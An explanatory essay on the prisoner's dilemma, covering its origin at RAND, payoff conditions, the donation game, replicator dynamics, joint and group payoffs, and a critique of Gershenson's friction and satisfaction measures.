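# Individual defection and group payoff in the prisoner's dilemma

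## What is the prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player who cooperates helps the other but gives up some of their own payoff, and a player who defects does neither. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Economists, philosophers and biologists have used the game for more than seventy years to think about arms races, shared resources and the evolution of helping behaviour. A Google Scholar search for its name in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the latest revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

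### Origin of the game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that had recruited mathematicians to work on military strategy. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, was then a young field. John Nash, a doctoral student, had proposed that players should settle on choices where none of them would gain by changing their own choice alone. Flood and Dresher doubted that real people would behave that way, so they built a game in which players would earn little by following Nash's prediction, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times for pennies.

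Roth (1993) reports the results in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. If the two men had followed the prediction in every round, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. If they had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents, which Flood and Dresher read as evidence against the theory. Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people make up one long game, in which each can react to what the other has done. He was also surprised at how much money the pair had failed to earn, and remarked that "one would have thought them more rational."

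Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, added the prisoners a few months later. He had seen the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005), who learned about the talk from Tucker, dates its handout to May 1950. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells with enough evidence to convict them only of a minor offence, and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is the cooperative choice, because it helps the other prisoner.

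Tucker titled his handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Raiffa had come across the game independently in 1950, as a student at the University of Michigan. He told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that, paradoxically, "two wise players do worse than two dumb players". He never claimed the discovery, and he thought economists had probably long known the underlying point.

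### The payoff matrix and the donation game

Game theorists write the game as a table. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the "reward" for mutual cooperation, P the "punishment" for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. T > R means that defecting gives a higher payoff against a cooperator, and P > S means that it also does so against a defector. R > P means that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Only the order of the four numbers matters, and the two players can have different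 payoffs. In Flood and Dresher's original game, Row could get 1, ½, 0 or −1 pennies in each round, and Column could get 2, 1, ½ or −1.

The simplest quantitative version is the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b > c > 0. A defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit. If c = 1 and b = 3, two cooperators each receive 3 and give up 1, for a net payoff of 2. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3.

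| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so Row doesn't need to predict Column's choice or know what Column wants. A choice that gives a player more whatever the other player does is called dominant. Column faces the same payoffs, so defection is dominant for Column too. Both therefore defect and get 0 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

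Ordinary trade has this structure too, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both hand over their caps, each has 3. If both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other, who now has both caps, has 4. These are the payoffs of the donation game with 1 added to each, so any market in caps needs some way to ensure that both caps change hands.

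A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. Under mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 0 to −1, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

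A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, because both players go from 0 to 2. No Pareto improvement is possible from the other three outcomes. This includes the two unequal ones, since any change would leave the player who has 3 with less. Mutual defection is therefore the only outcome that neither player has a reason to leave on their own, and also the only one that both would want to leave together. Raiffa remarked that if the players could talk beforehand and sign a binding agreement, they would agree to cooperate.

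### Two measures of a defector's advantage

The donation game contains two numbers that could both pass for the advantage of defecting. One is 1 and the other is 4.

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains c = 1, the saved cost of helping. The help the player receives depends on the partner's choice, so the gain is the same whether the partner cooperates or defects. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can differ, since it is T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. For Row in Flood and Dresher's game, these gains were half a penny and a whole penny.

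A defector who meets a cooperator also finishes ahead of that cooperator, with 3 against −1, a lead of b + c = 4. Most of that lead is the cooperator's loss. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if one then switches to defection, that player's payoff rises by 1 to 3 while the partner's falls by 3 to −1. Defecting therefore gains only 1 for a player who cares just about their own payoff, and the full 4 counts as a gain only for a player whose aim is to beat the partner.

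### Payoffs as wants and payoffs as growth rates

Which of these numbers matters depends on what a payoff stands for. On one reading, it measures what a player wants, which doesn't have to be selfish. Two people with generous but different goals can each pursue their own goal sensibly and both achieve less than if neither had. But if Row wants Column to do well, Row's payoffs must already include that wish, and a strong enough wish reorders them so that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

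On the other reading, the payoff is the rate at which a type of behaviour spreads, and nobody has to want or choose anything. Biologists equate it with fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves over its life. In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert credits this step to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who adapted game theory to evolution in the 1970s. Behaviour can also spread by imitation. Under one imitation rule, an individual compares its payoff with that of another chosen at random. If the other has done better, the individual copies its behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this rule leads to the same equation as reproduction does.

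A player choosing between cooperation and defection compares their own two payoffs, and defecting pays c more. Reproduction and imitation depend instead on the payoff gap between individuals, which is b + c when a defector meets a cooperator. If every member of a population of N is equally likely to meet every other member, defectors earn c + b/(N − 1) more than cooperators on average, according to a derivation in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*. The second term arises because nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap falls from 4 in a population of two to 2 in a population of four and 1.01 in a population of 301. In a very large population the gap is practically equal to c, so one can use c for both comparisons.

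### Why cooperators decline in a well-mixed population

Biologists call a population well-mixed if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a very large population of this kind. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and always pays the cost, so its average payoff is f_C = bx − c. A defector meets cooperators just as often and pays nothing, so its average payoff is f_D = bx. The average over the whole population, f̄, is (b − c)x. The replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, then gives the rate at which the cooperators' share changes:

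dx/dt = x(f_C − f̄)

The share of a type changes at a rate equal to its present share times the difference between its payoff and the population's average payoff. A type therefore spreads if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. For cooperators, the difference f_C − f̄ is −c(1 − x), which is negative whenever there are any defectors, so cooperators decline from every mixed starting point until none are left.

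At x = 0.9, for example, cooperators earn 1.7, defectors earn 2.7 and the average is 1.8. At x = 0.5 the figures are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. Everyone earns less, and defectors still earn exactly 1 more than cooperators. The benefit b drops out of the rate of decline because in a well-mixed population a cooperator's help reaches cooperators and defectors equally. Making the help more valuable raises both payoffs by the same amount, so it does not slow the cooperators' decline.

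This result requires random mixing. If cooperators mostly meet other cooperators, they get more of the help, and the formula for f_C no longer holds. The result also requires the game to be the only source of differences in reproduction. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, consider this assumption unsafe for many of the systems to which biologists apply the equation. In one of their examples, the interaction between two types has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. When both types have the same intrinsic growth rate (the rate at which each would grow if rare and left to itself), the cooperators die out. When the cooperators' rate is 1.5 and the defectors' is 1, the two types coexist with the same payoffs as before.

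Musk oxen form a defensive ring against wolves, and meerkats take turns standing guard. Both are popular illustrations of the conflict between individual and group, but Hauert considers it largely unresolved whether the animals' payoffs have the order that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

### Individual and group levels

A "level" in this subject is a way of scoring the same events, either for each individual or for the pair or group as a whole. A pair makes no choices of its own, and in these games its joint payoff is just the sum of what its two members receive. When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1, so the joint payoff is 2.

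A population's score is usually the average payoff of its members. Defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the proportion of each, yet the average payoff falls as defectors spread. These statements are consistent because the first compares individuals at a given moment, while the second compares the whole population with its earlier state.

Each player's ranking of the four outcomes is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma or a Pareto improvement. Scoring a group by the sum or average of its members' payoffs requires the extra assumption that the payoffs share a common unit. Payoffs counted in pennies or offspring do, but two prisoners' feelings about jail do not, unless somebody decides how to weigh a year of one person's life against a year of another's. The donation game avoids the problem by measuring b and c in the same unit for both players.

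## How does one player's defection change the payoff of the pair?

### Joint payoff in the donation game

When a player cooperates in the donation game, that player loses c and the other gains b, so the pair's total rises by b − c. The pair therefore gets 2(b − c) if both players cooperate, b − c if one does and 0 if neither does. With b = 3 and c = 1, these totals are 4, 2 and 0.

Each switch to defection therefore lowers the pair's total payoff by b − c = 2, whatever the partner does. If two cooperators both switch, each gains 1 from their own defection and loses 3 from the other's, so each ends up 2 worse off.

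As b increases, the pair's loss from a defection grows without limit, while the defector's gain stays the same. If help were worth 30 instead of 3, a defector would still gain 1, but the pair would lose 29. The complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson averages such losses and gains over the interacting agents and calls the result friction.

### Joint payoff in other prisoner's dilemmas

In a general prisoner's dilemma, the pair's total is 2R if both cooperate, T + S if one defects and 2P if both defect. When one of two cooperators defects, the total changes by (T + S) − 2R. The defector gains T − R and the partner loses R − S, so the total falls only if the partner loses more than the defector gains. When the remaining cooperator also defects, that player gains P − S, the partner loses T − P, and the total changes by 2P − (T + S).

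The ranking T > R > P > S makes all four differences positive but does not determine their relative sizes, so neither change in the total has a fixed sign. The two changes add up to 2P − 2R, which is always negative, so at least one defection must lower the total, but the other can raise it.

| T, R, P, S | Total with two cooperators | Total with one | Total with none | Change when one cooperator defects | Change when the other defects too |
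|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | +1 | −5 |
| 4, 3, 2, −1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | −3 | +1 |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each defection lowers the total, as in the donation game, though by unequal amounts.

In *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, Neill (2003) derives the payoffs 7, 3, 1 and 0 from a story about two competing companies. In each period, a company can release a new version of its product, at a cost of 2, or wait. A company that releases alone captures the whole market and takes in 9, while its competitor gets nothing. If both release or both wait, each takes in 3. Waiting is the cooperative choice. Releasing is dominant, and if both companies release, each nets 1 instead of the 3 it would have made if both had waited, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But the joint profit is highest when exactly one company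 releases. If the two alternate, each averages 3.5 per period, more than the 3 each gets if both always wait.

Neill's other example is a danger that one member of the group has to face. Young male dwarf mongooses take turns watching for predators. The one on watch runs a greater risk of being eaten, and the group doesn't need a second guard at the same post.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, a lone cooperator makes the pair worse off than if neither had cooperated. Cooperating with a defector lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3 and raises the defector's by only 2. The same was true in Flood and Dresher's original game when Row defected. The pair got nothing in total if Column cooperated (Row gained a penny and Column lost one), but half a penny if Column defected.

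Suppose both players cared only about their combined payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, both would always cooperate. With 7, 3, 1, 0, each would want to choose the opposite of the other, and with 4, 3, 2, −1, each would want to choose the same as the other. In the last two games, they could therefore miss the highest combined payoff if they chose without knowing each other's choice.

### Why many authors require 2R > T + S

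Many authors rule out the case 7, 3, 1, 0 by adding the condition 2R > T + S to the definition. *Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) explains the usual reason, which is that in repeated play the condition keeps players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The condition also makes mutual cooperation the only outcome with the highest total, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) points out. *Smale Strategies For The N-Person Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) has a version for many players, in which each additional cooperator must raise the others' total payoff by more than that player loses by cooperating.

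Some results depend on the condition that 2R > T + S. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) studies populations in which people earn good or bad reputations by how they treat others. It compares more than a million moral codes, but only in games where mutual cooperation gives the highest total. Under the most stable codes, two people in bad standing should both cooperate to make amends. Someone who defects instead gets T in that round, stays in bad standing, and gets S in the next round while making amends. Someone who follows the code gets R in both rounds, which is more in total because 2R > T + S. If the inequality went the other way, this step of the argument would fail.

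Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, objects that researchers have neglected the games that the condition excludes, although those games pose an equivalent problem of cooperation. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) also notes that authors often leave out this case, even though straightforward examples exist. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), however, argues that a game in which more cooperation can lower the total is better seen as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem. This is partly compatible with Stark's view, since he also describes taking turns as a problem of both cooperation and coordination.

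The dispute is partly about what to call these games, but it also affects what one can infer from the theory. For an individual, a game with payoffs 7, 3, 1, 0 is as much of a dilemma as one with 5, 3, 1, 0, because defection is dominant in both and both players do worse if both defect. An author who requires 2R > T + S has assumed that defecting on a cooperator lowers the pair's total payoff, so this harm is not a finding about prisoner's dilemmas in general.

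The matching condition for a pair that starts from mutual defection is T + S > 2P, which means that a lone cooperator raises the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that no known definition includes this condition, so the payoffs 4, 3, 2, −1, which fail it, still make a prisoner's dilemma even by the stricter standard. If both conditions hold, cooperating always raises the partner's payoff by more than it lowers the cooperator's. The philosopher David Gauthier made the game central to his work on morality because of this property. Bill and Rose's exchange of caps has it, since the total is 6 if both hand over their caps, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does.

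Taking turns is harder than steady cooperation because the players must agree on whose turn it is. Neill points out that antitrust law may forbid the two companies in his example from discussing it. Each player also has to accept the worst payoff every other round and trust the partner to do the same. Stark notes that taking turns is not an equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Still, some pairs did it when Sibly and Tisdell, in *Cooperation and turn taking in finitely-repeated prisoners' dilemmas*, had them play a game of this kind for a limited number of rounds. Half of the pairs took turns, and 37.5% kept it up to the final round, when the player whose turn it was to cooperate could expect nothing in return.

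### Average payoff in a group

The same three totals determine the average payoff in a large group whose members pair up at random. Suppose a fraction x of the group cooperates. A random pair then consists of two cooperators with probability x², a cooperator and a defector with probability 2x(1 − x), and two defectors with probability (1 − x)². The average payoff per person in these pairs is R, (T + S)/2 and P, so the average for the group is

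G(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P

Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, rearranges this by powers of x:

G(x) = P + (T + S − 2P)x + (R + P − T − S)x²

In the donation game R + P equals T + S, so the last term vanishes and G(x) is the straight line (b − c)x. In other prisoner's dilemmas, as Cooney notes, the coefficients of x and x² can each be positive, negative or zero. The average payoff then follows a curve that may not rise over the whole range of x.

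| Share of cooperators | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.69 | 2.25 | 2.69 | 3 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.06 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, −1 | 2 | 1.88 | 2 | 2.38 | 3 |

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, a few cooperators in a group of defectors lower the average payoff, because they nearly always meet defectors. The group does better than if everyone defected only when more than half of its members cooperate.

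With 7, 3, 1, 0, the average peaks before everyone cooperates. This happens whenever T + S > 2R. The slope of G(x) at x = 1 is 2R − (T + S), so if T + S is larger, the curve is already falling when it reaches full cooperation. A few defectors among cooperators nearly always meet cooperators, and each of them turns a pair worth 2R into a pair worth T + S. Stark gives the best share of cooperators as

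x* = (T + S − 2P) / (2(T + S − R − P))

For payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, the best share of cooperators, x*, is 5/6, which gives an average payoff of 3.08. This is barely more than the 3 that everyone gets under full cooperation, and well below the 3.5 that two players average by taking turns. Although the best pair has one cooperator and one defector, a group split evenly between the two averages only 2.75, because random pairing puts a quarter of the pairs together as two defectors, who get only 1 each. Stark points out that x* is also the best probability of cooperating for two players who each decide at random. They average 3.08 rather than 3.5 because they don't coordinate.

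A more familiar case is Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which herdsmen ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many cattle on it. If each herdsman owns one cow, cooperating means keeping it off the grass. A pasture can feed a few cows with almost no damage, so the total payoff is highest when some herdsmen defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns that an institution that removes the incentive to defect may push the herdsmen past the best level of cooperation, towards a pasture that nobody uses.

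### The interaction term

The donation game can produce the same effect with one change. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) add d, which can be positive or negative, to each player's payoff when both cooperate. R becomes b − c + d, and the other three payoffs stay the same.

Neill's example of a negative d is a pair of clashing gifts. A gift costs the giver 4 and is worth 8 to the recipient, so two people who exchange gifts should each come out 4 ahead. If the gifts are duplicates, and the hassle of returning them reduces each person's payoff by 3, they each come out only 1 ahead. Gifts also clash in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", where a wife sells her hair to buy a fob for her husband's watch, and he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair.

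The game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as d lies between c − b and c, or between −2 and 1 in the running example. If d is higher, a player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, and if it is lower, two cooperators do worse than two defectors. Within the range, a player who defects against a cooperator gains c − d, and the partner loses b + d.

| d | Defector's gain | Partner's loss | Change in the pair's total | Best share of cooperators |
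|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 | 2/3 |

As d falls, defecting becomes more profitable for the individual and less harmful to the partner. At d = −1 the defector's gain equals the partner's loss, and below that a pair has a higher total payoff with one defector than with none.

The average payoff in a group is now G(x) = (b − c)x + dx². If d is below −(b − c)/2, the average payoff peaks when the share of cooperators is x* = −(b − c)/(2d). (Cooney and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which would make the share negative.) With b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, the best share is 2/3 and the average payoff is 0.67, against 0.5 when everyone cooperates. Cooney's 2018 paper cites a laboratory case in which, under certain conditions, yeast groups did best with a mix of cooperators and cheaters.

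In the best group, where two thirds cooperate, a cooperator gets 0 on average and a defector gets 2. The cooperators are worse off than if everyone cooperated, when they would get 0.5 each, and no better off than if everyone defected. If payoffs are growth rates, the group does not stay at this share, because defectors earn more at every value of x and the share of cooperators falls past 2/3 towards zero.

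### Comparing payoffs between players

All of these totals and averages assume that the players' payoffs share a common unit, and a different choice of units can reverse the results. Suppose that Row defects on Column in the donation game and that a unit of payoff matters w times as much for Row as for Column. Row's gain then counts as wc and Column's loss as b, so the total falls only if w is less than b/c, which is 3 in the running example. Someone who thinks that a unit matters four times as much to Row, perhaps because Row is much poorer, will conclude that Row's defection raises the total. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, if the payoffs of the player who keeps cooperating count double, the other player's defection lowers the total from 9 to 7 instead of raising it from 6 to 7.

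Mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection under any positive weights, because each player gets more. But without weights, a pair with one defector can't be ranked against either outcome, because the defector gets more than a player in either and the cooperator gets less. The claim that each defection harms the pair therefore requires a common unit for the two players' payoffs.

Players can also compare taking turns defecting with steady cooperation without a common unit, because each player looks only at their own payoffs. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 3.5 from alternating and gets 3 from steady cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test that works even if the players' payoffs differ. It compares Row's T − R times Column's T − R with Row's R − S times Column's R − S. If the first product is larger, some mixture of choices gives both players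 more on average than steady cooperation does. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten, so the result stays the same.

The group with one third defectors fails a test of this kind. Its average payoff is higher than that of a group made up only of cooperators, but its cooperators are worse off, and whether the defectors' gain makes up for that loss depends on how one weighs the two. The weighing is less of a problem if payoffs are growth rates, because the average payoff is then the whole group's growth rate, however unequally its members contribute to it.

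## Does less friction between agents mean more satisfaction for the system they form?

Gershenson designs self-organising systems, in which the parts produce the behaviour of the whole by reacting to each other without a central controller. His main premise is that a system performs better with less friction between its parts. He first used it to design traffic lights and later applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, the premise follows from arithmetic. In other systems, whether it holds depends on how one defines the system's satisfaction. Even where it holds, it gives a player no reason to stop defecting.

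### Satisfaction, friction and mediators

In *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* (2005), Gershenson calls anything that acts on its surroundings an agent, such as a trader or a school of fish. An observer ascribes goals to the agent, and its satisfaction, σ, is the degree to which it has reached them, from 0 to 1. A system is also an agent, and its satisfaction depends on that of its parts. If the parts are all alike, the system's satisfaction is the average of theirs. If they differ, some count for more than others, and the formula may be more complicated. One way to estimate a part's importance is to remove or alter it and see how the system changes, as biologists do with nervous systems.

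Friction measures the satisfaction agents lose when they get in each other's way. Synergy is the opposite, when agents help each other on balance. A mediator is anything that reduces friction and promotes synergy. Gershenson's standard example is traffic lights, which determine which driver uses a crossing first.

Gershenson lists six ways to deal with an agent B that harms an agent A. A can put up with B by moving away or finding other resources, B can change its behaviour, or both can adjust. A mediator can also force B to change, or eliminate B. Finally, B can destroy itself for the sake of the system. Gershenson accepts that some of these remedies leave an agent worse off. He writes that a mediator should try to maximise the satisfaction of the system, but will not necessarily maximise that of the agents. One of his ways of increasing synergy is "exploitation", which forces an agent to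 give up some satisfaction so that the system gains.

### Friction in the donation game

Gershenson (2008), in *The Sigma Profile*, gives a formula for the friction between two agents A and B:

φ = −(Δσ_A + Δσ_B) / 2

Here Δσ_A and Δσ_B are the changes in A's and B's satisfaction. Friction is thus the average loss in satisfaction. It is positive if one agent loses more than the other gains, and negative if the two gain on balance. The same definition applies to larger groups.

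He then takes payoffs in the donation game as satisfaction. They don't lie between 0 and 1, but one could rescale them without changing which outcomes rank higher. He measures the changes from zero, which is what two defectors get. Two cooperators gain b − c each, so the friction between them is −(b − c). If only one player cooperates, the changes are −c and b, and friction is −(b − c)/2. Between two defectors it is 0. For the satisfaction of the pair he takes the sum of the two payoffs, a choice he himself calls naive. This is the joint payoff of the previous section: 2(b − c), b − c or 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the figures are:

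| | Row's satisfaction | Column's satisfaction | Friction | Pair's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Only Row cooperates | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Only Column cooperates | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gershenson concludes that reducing friction between the players increases the satisfaction of the system, but this follows from the definitions alone. Friction is minus half the sum of the payoffs and the pair's satisfaction is the sum, so satisfaction (the last column) is always minus twice friction (the column before it). The same would be true of payoffs picked at random, so the result doesn't depend on anything particular to the prisoner's dilemma.

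Reducing friction is also not always the same as cooperating, although Gershenson describes it as a generalisation of cooperation. In Neill's game between two companies, with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, friction relative to mutual defection is −2 if both cooperate and −2.5 if only one does. A mediator minimising friction in this game would have one company release its product while the other waited.

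### Systems that are not the sum of their members

The 2008 paper adds, citing earlier work, that the result also holds when the system's satisfaction is not the sum of its members'. The 2005 paper argues for the link by calling it a "useful tautology". Each part's weight reflects how much its satisfaction matters to the whole, so raising the satisfaction of the parts raises that of the system. If some elements gain while the system loses, Gershenson writes, "we would not consider them as part of the system." His example is cancer cells, which one can describe as parasites on the body once their goals differ from the body's.

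In *Towards Self-organizing Bureaucracies*, Gershenson explains why it is a tautology that less friction between agents means more satisfaction for the system. The observer works out the agents' goals from what the system should do. If a clerk's goal is defined as whatever the ministry needs from that clerk, a ministry whose clerks all reach their goals must be doing its job. He adds that this differs from claiming that more satisfied agents always make a more satisfied system. Agents' goals can conflict, and somebody or something has to mediate.

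When the link isn't true by definition, it can fail, because the friction formula weights all agents equally and the system's satisfaction may not depend on them equally. Suppose two climbers on one rope can go on only if both are fit, so the pair's satisfaction equals that of its worse-off member. If both have been defecting and one starts to cooperate, friction falls from 0 to −1, but the pair's satisfaction also falls from 0 to −1, the cooperator's new payoff. The link also fails if a unit of payoff counts four times as much for Row as for Column, as in the previous section. If both have been cooperating and Row defects, the weighted total rises even though friction also rises, from −2 to −1.

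The objection that the agents in these examples don't form a proper system would also make it doubtful that two players in a prisoner's dilemma form one. If one of two cooperators defects, that player gains 1 and the pair loses 2. By the 2005 criterion, a player who does this is not part of the system. If both do it, the system has no members left, so there is nothing whose satisfaction could have fallen. But when the same two players move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each player gains and so does the pair, so both players qualify as parts. Whether they form a system therefore depends on which change one considers.

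The 2008 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the two players form a system. The 2005 paper is less consistent. It excludes elements that gain at the system's expense, but also warns that some elements of a system can "take advantage" of others and that a situation like the prisoner's dilemma might easily arise. The criterion protects the premise from counterexamples only by leaving out the cases in which individual and group interests conflict.

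This is less of a problem for an engineer, who can change a part's goal or remove the part if it scores well while the whole machine does badly. People already have their own goals, and Gershenson acknowledges that this leaves the designer of a social system less freedom.

Gershenson later built this link into the definition of friction. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2020) defines negative interactions, or friction, as those that damage a system's performance or goals. By this definition, less friction is better for any system. But we can no longer measure friction between the parts first and then predict how the whole will do, because we have to know an interaction's effect on the whole to tell whether it is friction.

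### What friction leaves out

A pair with one cooperator and one defector has a friction of −1, which counts as synergy, although the cooperator has lost 1. Friction is an average, so it doesn't show who gained and who lost. The 2005 paper also defines an agent's "dependence" as its satisfaction within the system minus its satisfaction on its own, and this does show the cooperator's loss. If a player who stays out of the game gets 0, the cooperator's dependence is −1 and the defector's is 3. Gershenson describes an agent with negative dependence as "enslaved" by the system. But to judge how well integrated the whole system is, he averages dependence over all agents. For this pair the average is 1, which again doesn't show the cooperator's loss.

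The sign of friction also depends on which outcome the players' payoffs are compared with. When one player cooperates and the other defects, friction is −1 relative to mutual defection. Relative to mutual cooperation it is +1, because the defector gains 1 and the partner loses 3.

Friction measures results, so it can fall while the motive to defect stays the same. A larger b lowers the friction between two cooperators, but each would still gain c by defecting. A mediator can change a player's best choice only by changing that gain.

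For example, Gershenson argues that the easier it is to pay taxes, the more people will pay them, which benefits both the state and the taxpayers. Simpler forms do make cooperating easier, and that may be enough for people who were put off mainly by the paperwork, but someone who evades the tax still keeps the money.

### The formula from 2005

The 2005 paper has a different formula, for the friction that a single agent i causes in a system of n agents:

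φ_i = −(Δσ_i + (n − 1)Δσ_sys) / n

This measure compares the agent with the whole system instead of with its partner. For a pair of agents, it is minus half the sum of the agent's change in satisfaction and the system's change in satisfaction.

With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators get 1 each. If one defects, the defector's payoff rises by 1 to 2 and the partner's falls by 2 to −1. If the system's satisfaction is the average of the two payoffs, as the paper proposes for systems with identical parts, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The 2005 formula gives −(1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25, which counts the defection as synergy, while the 2008 formula gives −(1 − 2)/2 = +0.5, which counts it as friction.

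The paper describes friction as one element's gain causing a greater loss to others. In the 2005 result, the partner loses twice what the defector gains, yet friction falls from 0 to −0.25, which contradicts that description. The system's satisfaction also halves, so the result is a counterexample to the main premise that less friction means more satisfaction.

The problem is that the formula counts the defector's gain twice, by itself and as part of the average, but counts the partner's loss only as part of the average. For any b and c, the result is (b − 3c)/4, so a defection counts as friction only if the partner loses more than three times what the defector gains. With b = 3 and c = 1, the result is exactly 0. In larger systems, the others' combined loss has to exceed a smaller multiple of the gain, but that multiple is never less than two.

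If the system's satisfaction is the sum of the payoffs instead of the average, the formula gives (b − 2c)/2, which is 0 for b = 2 and 0.5 for b = 3. A footnote in the paper allows a third version that compares two agents directly. Replacing the system's change with the partner's gives the 2008 formula, which counts each player once.

### The σ profile and repeated games

The σ profile graphs satisfaction at different scales. For the donation game, the horizontal axis has two positions, individual and pair, and each combination of choices has its own values at each. With b = 3 and c = 1, defecting against a cooperator gives the individual the highest satisfaction, 3, and mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest, 4. Gershenson notes that the payoff matrix already contains all of this. The graph makes the conflict easier to see, and it can also represent systems whose satisfaction is less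 simply related to that of their parts.

He also draws a profile with five scales, from atoms to societies, and makes the stronger claim that a larger structure can maintain itself only if its satisfaction is at least as high as that of its components. He adds that the scale with the highest satisfaction reflects how organised the system is. This requires comparing a pair's satisfaction with an individual's, and the result depends on whether the pair's satisfaction is the sum or the average of its members', even when the players and their choices stay the same. If it is the sum, the pair's best value is 4, which is higher than the individual's best value of 3. If it is the average, the pair's best value is only 2, so the individual scale has the highest satisfaction.

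The scales of a profile can also be periods of time. Gershenson compares a single game with a series of games between the same two players, who each either always cooperate or always defect. He assumes that players can afford to help only while their satisfaction is not negative. A cooperator who starts at 0 and meets a defector helps once, drops to −1 and has nothing left to give. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector gets 3 in total, however long the series lasts. Two cooperators get 2 each per game and have overtaken the defector by the second game. (With b = 2, the value in his graph, they do so in the third.)

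This result depends on the assumption about resources. Without it, the defector would get 3 in every game and stay ahead forever. If the cooperator started with savings of 9, the defector could collect help ten times, for a total of 30, and two cooperators would need 16 games to overtake the defector. A defector who could move on to a new cooperator after each game would never run out of help.

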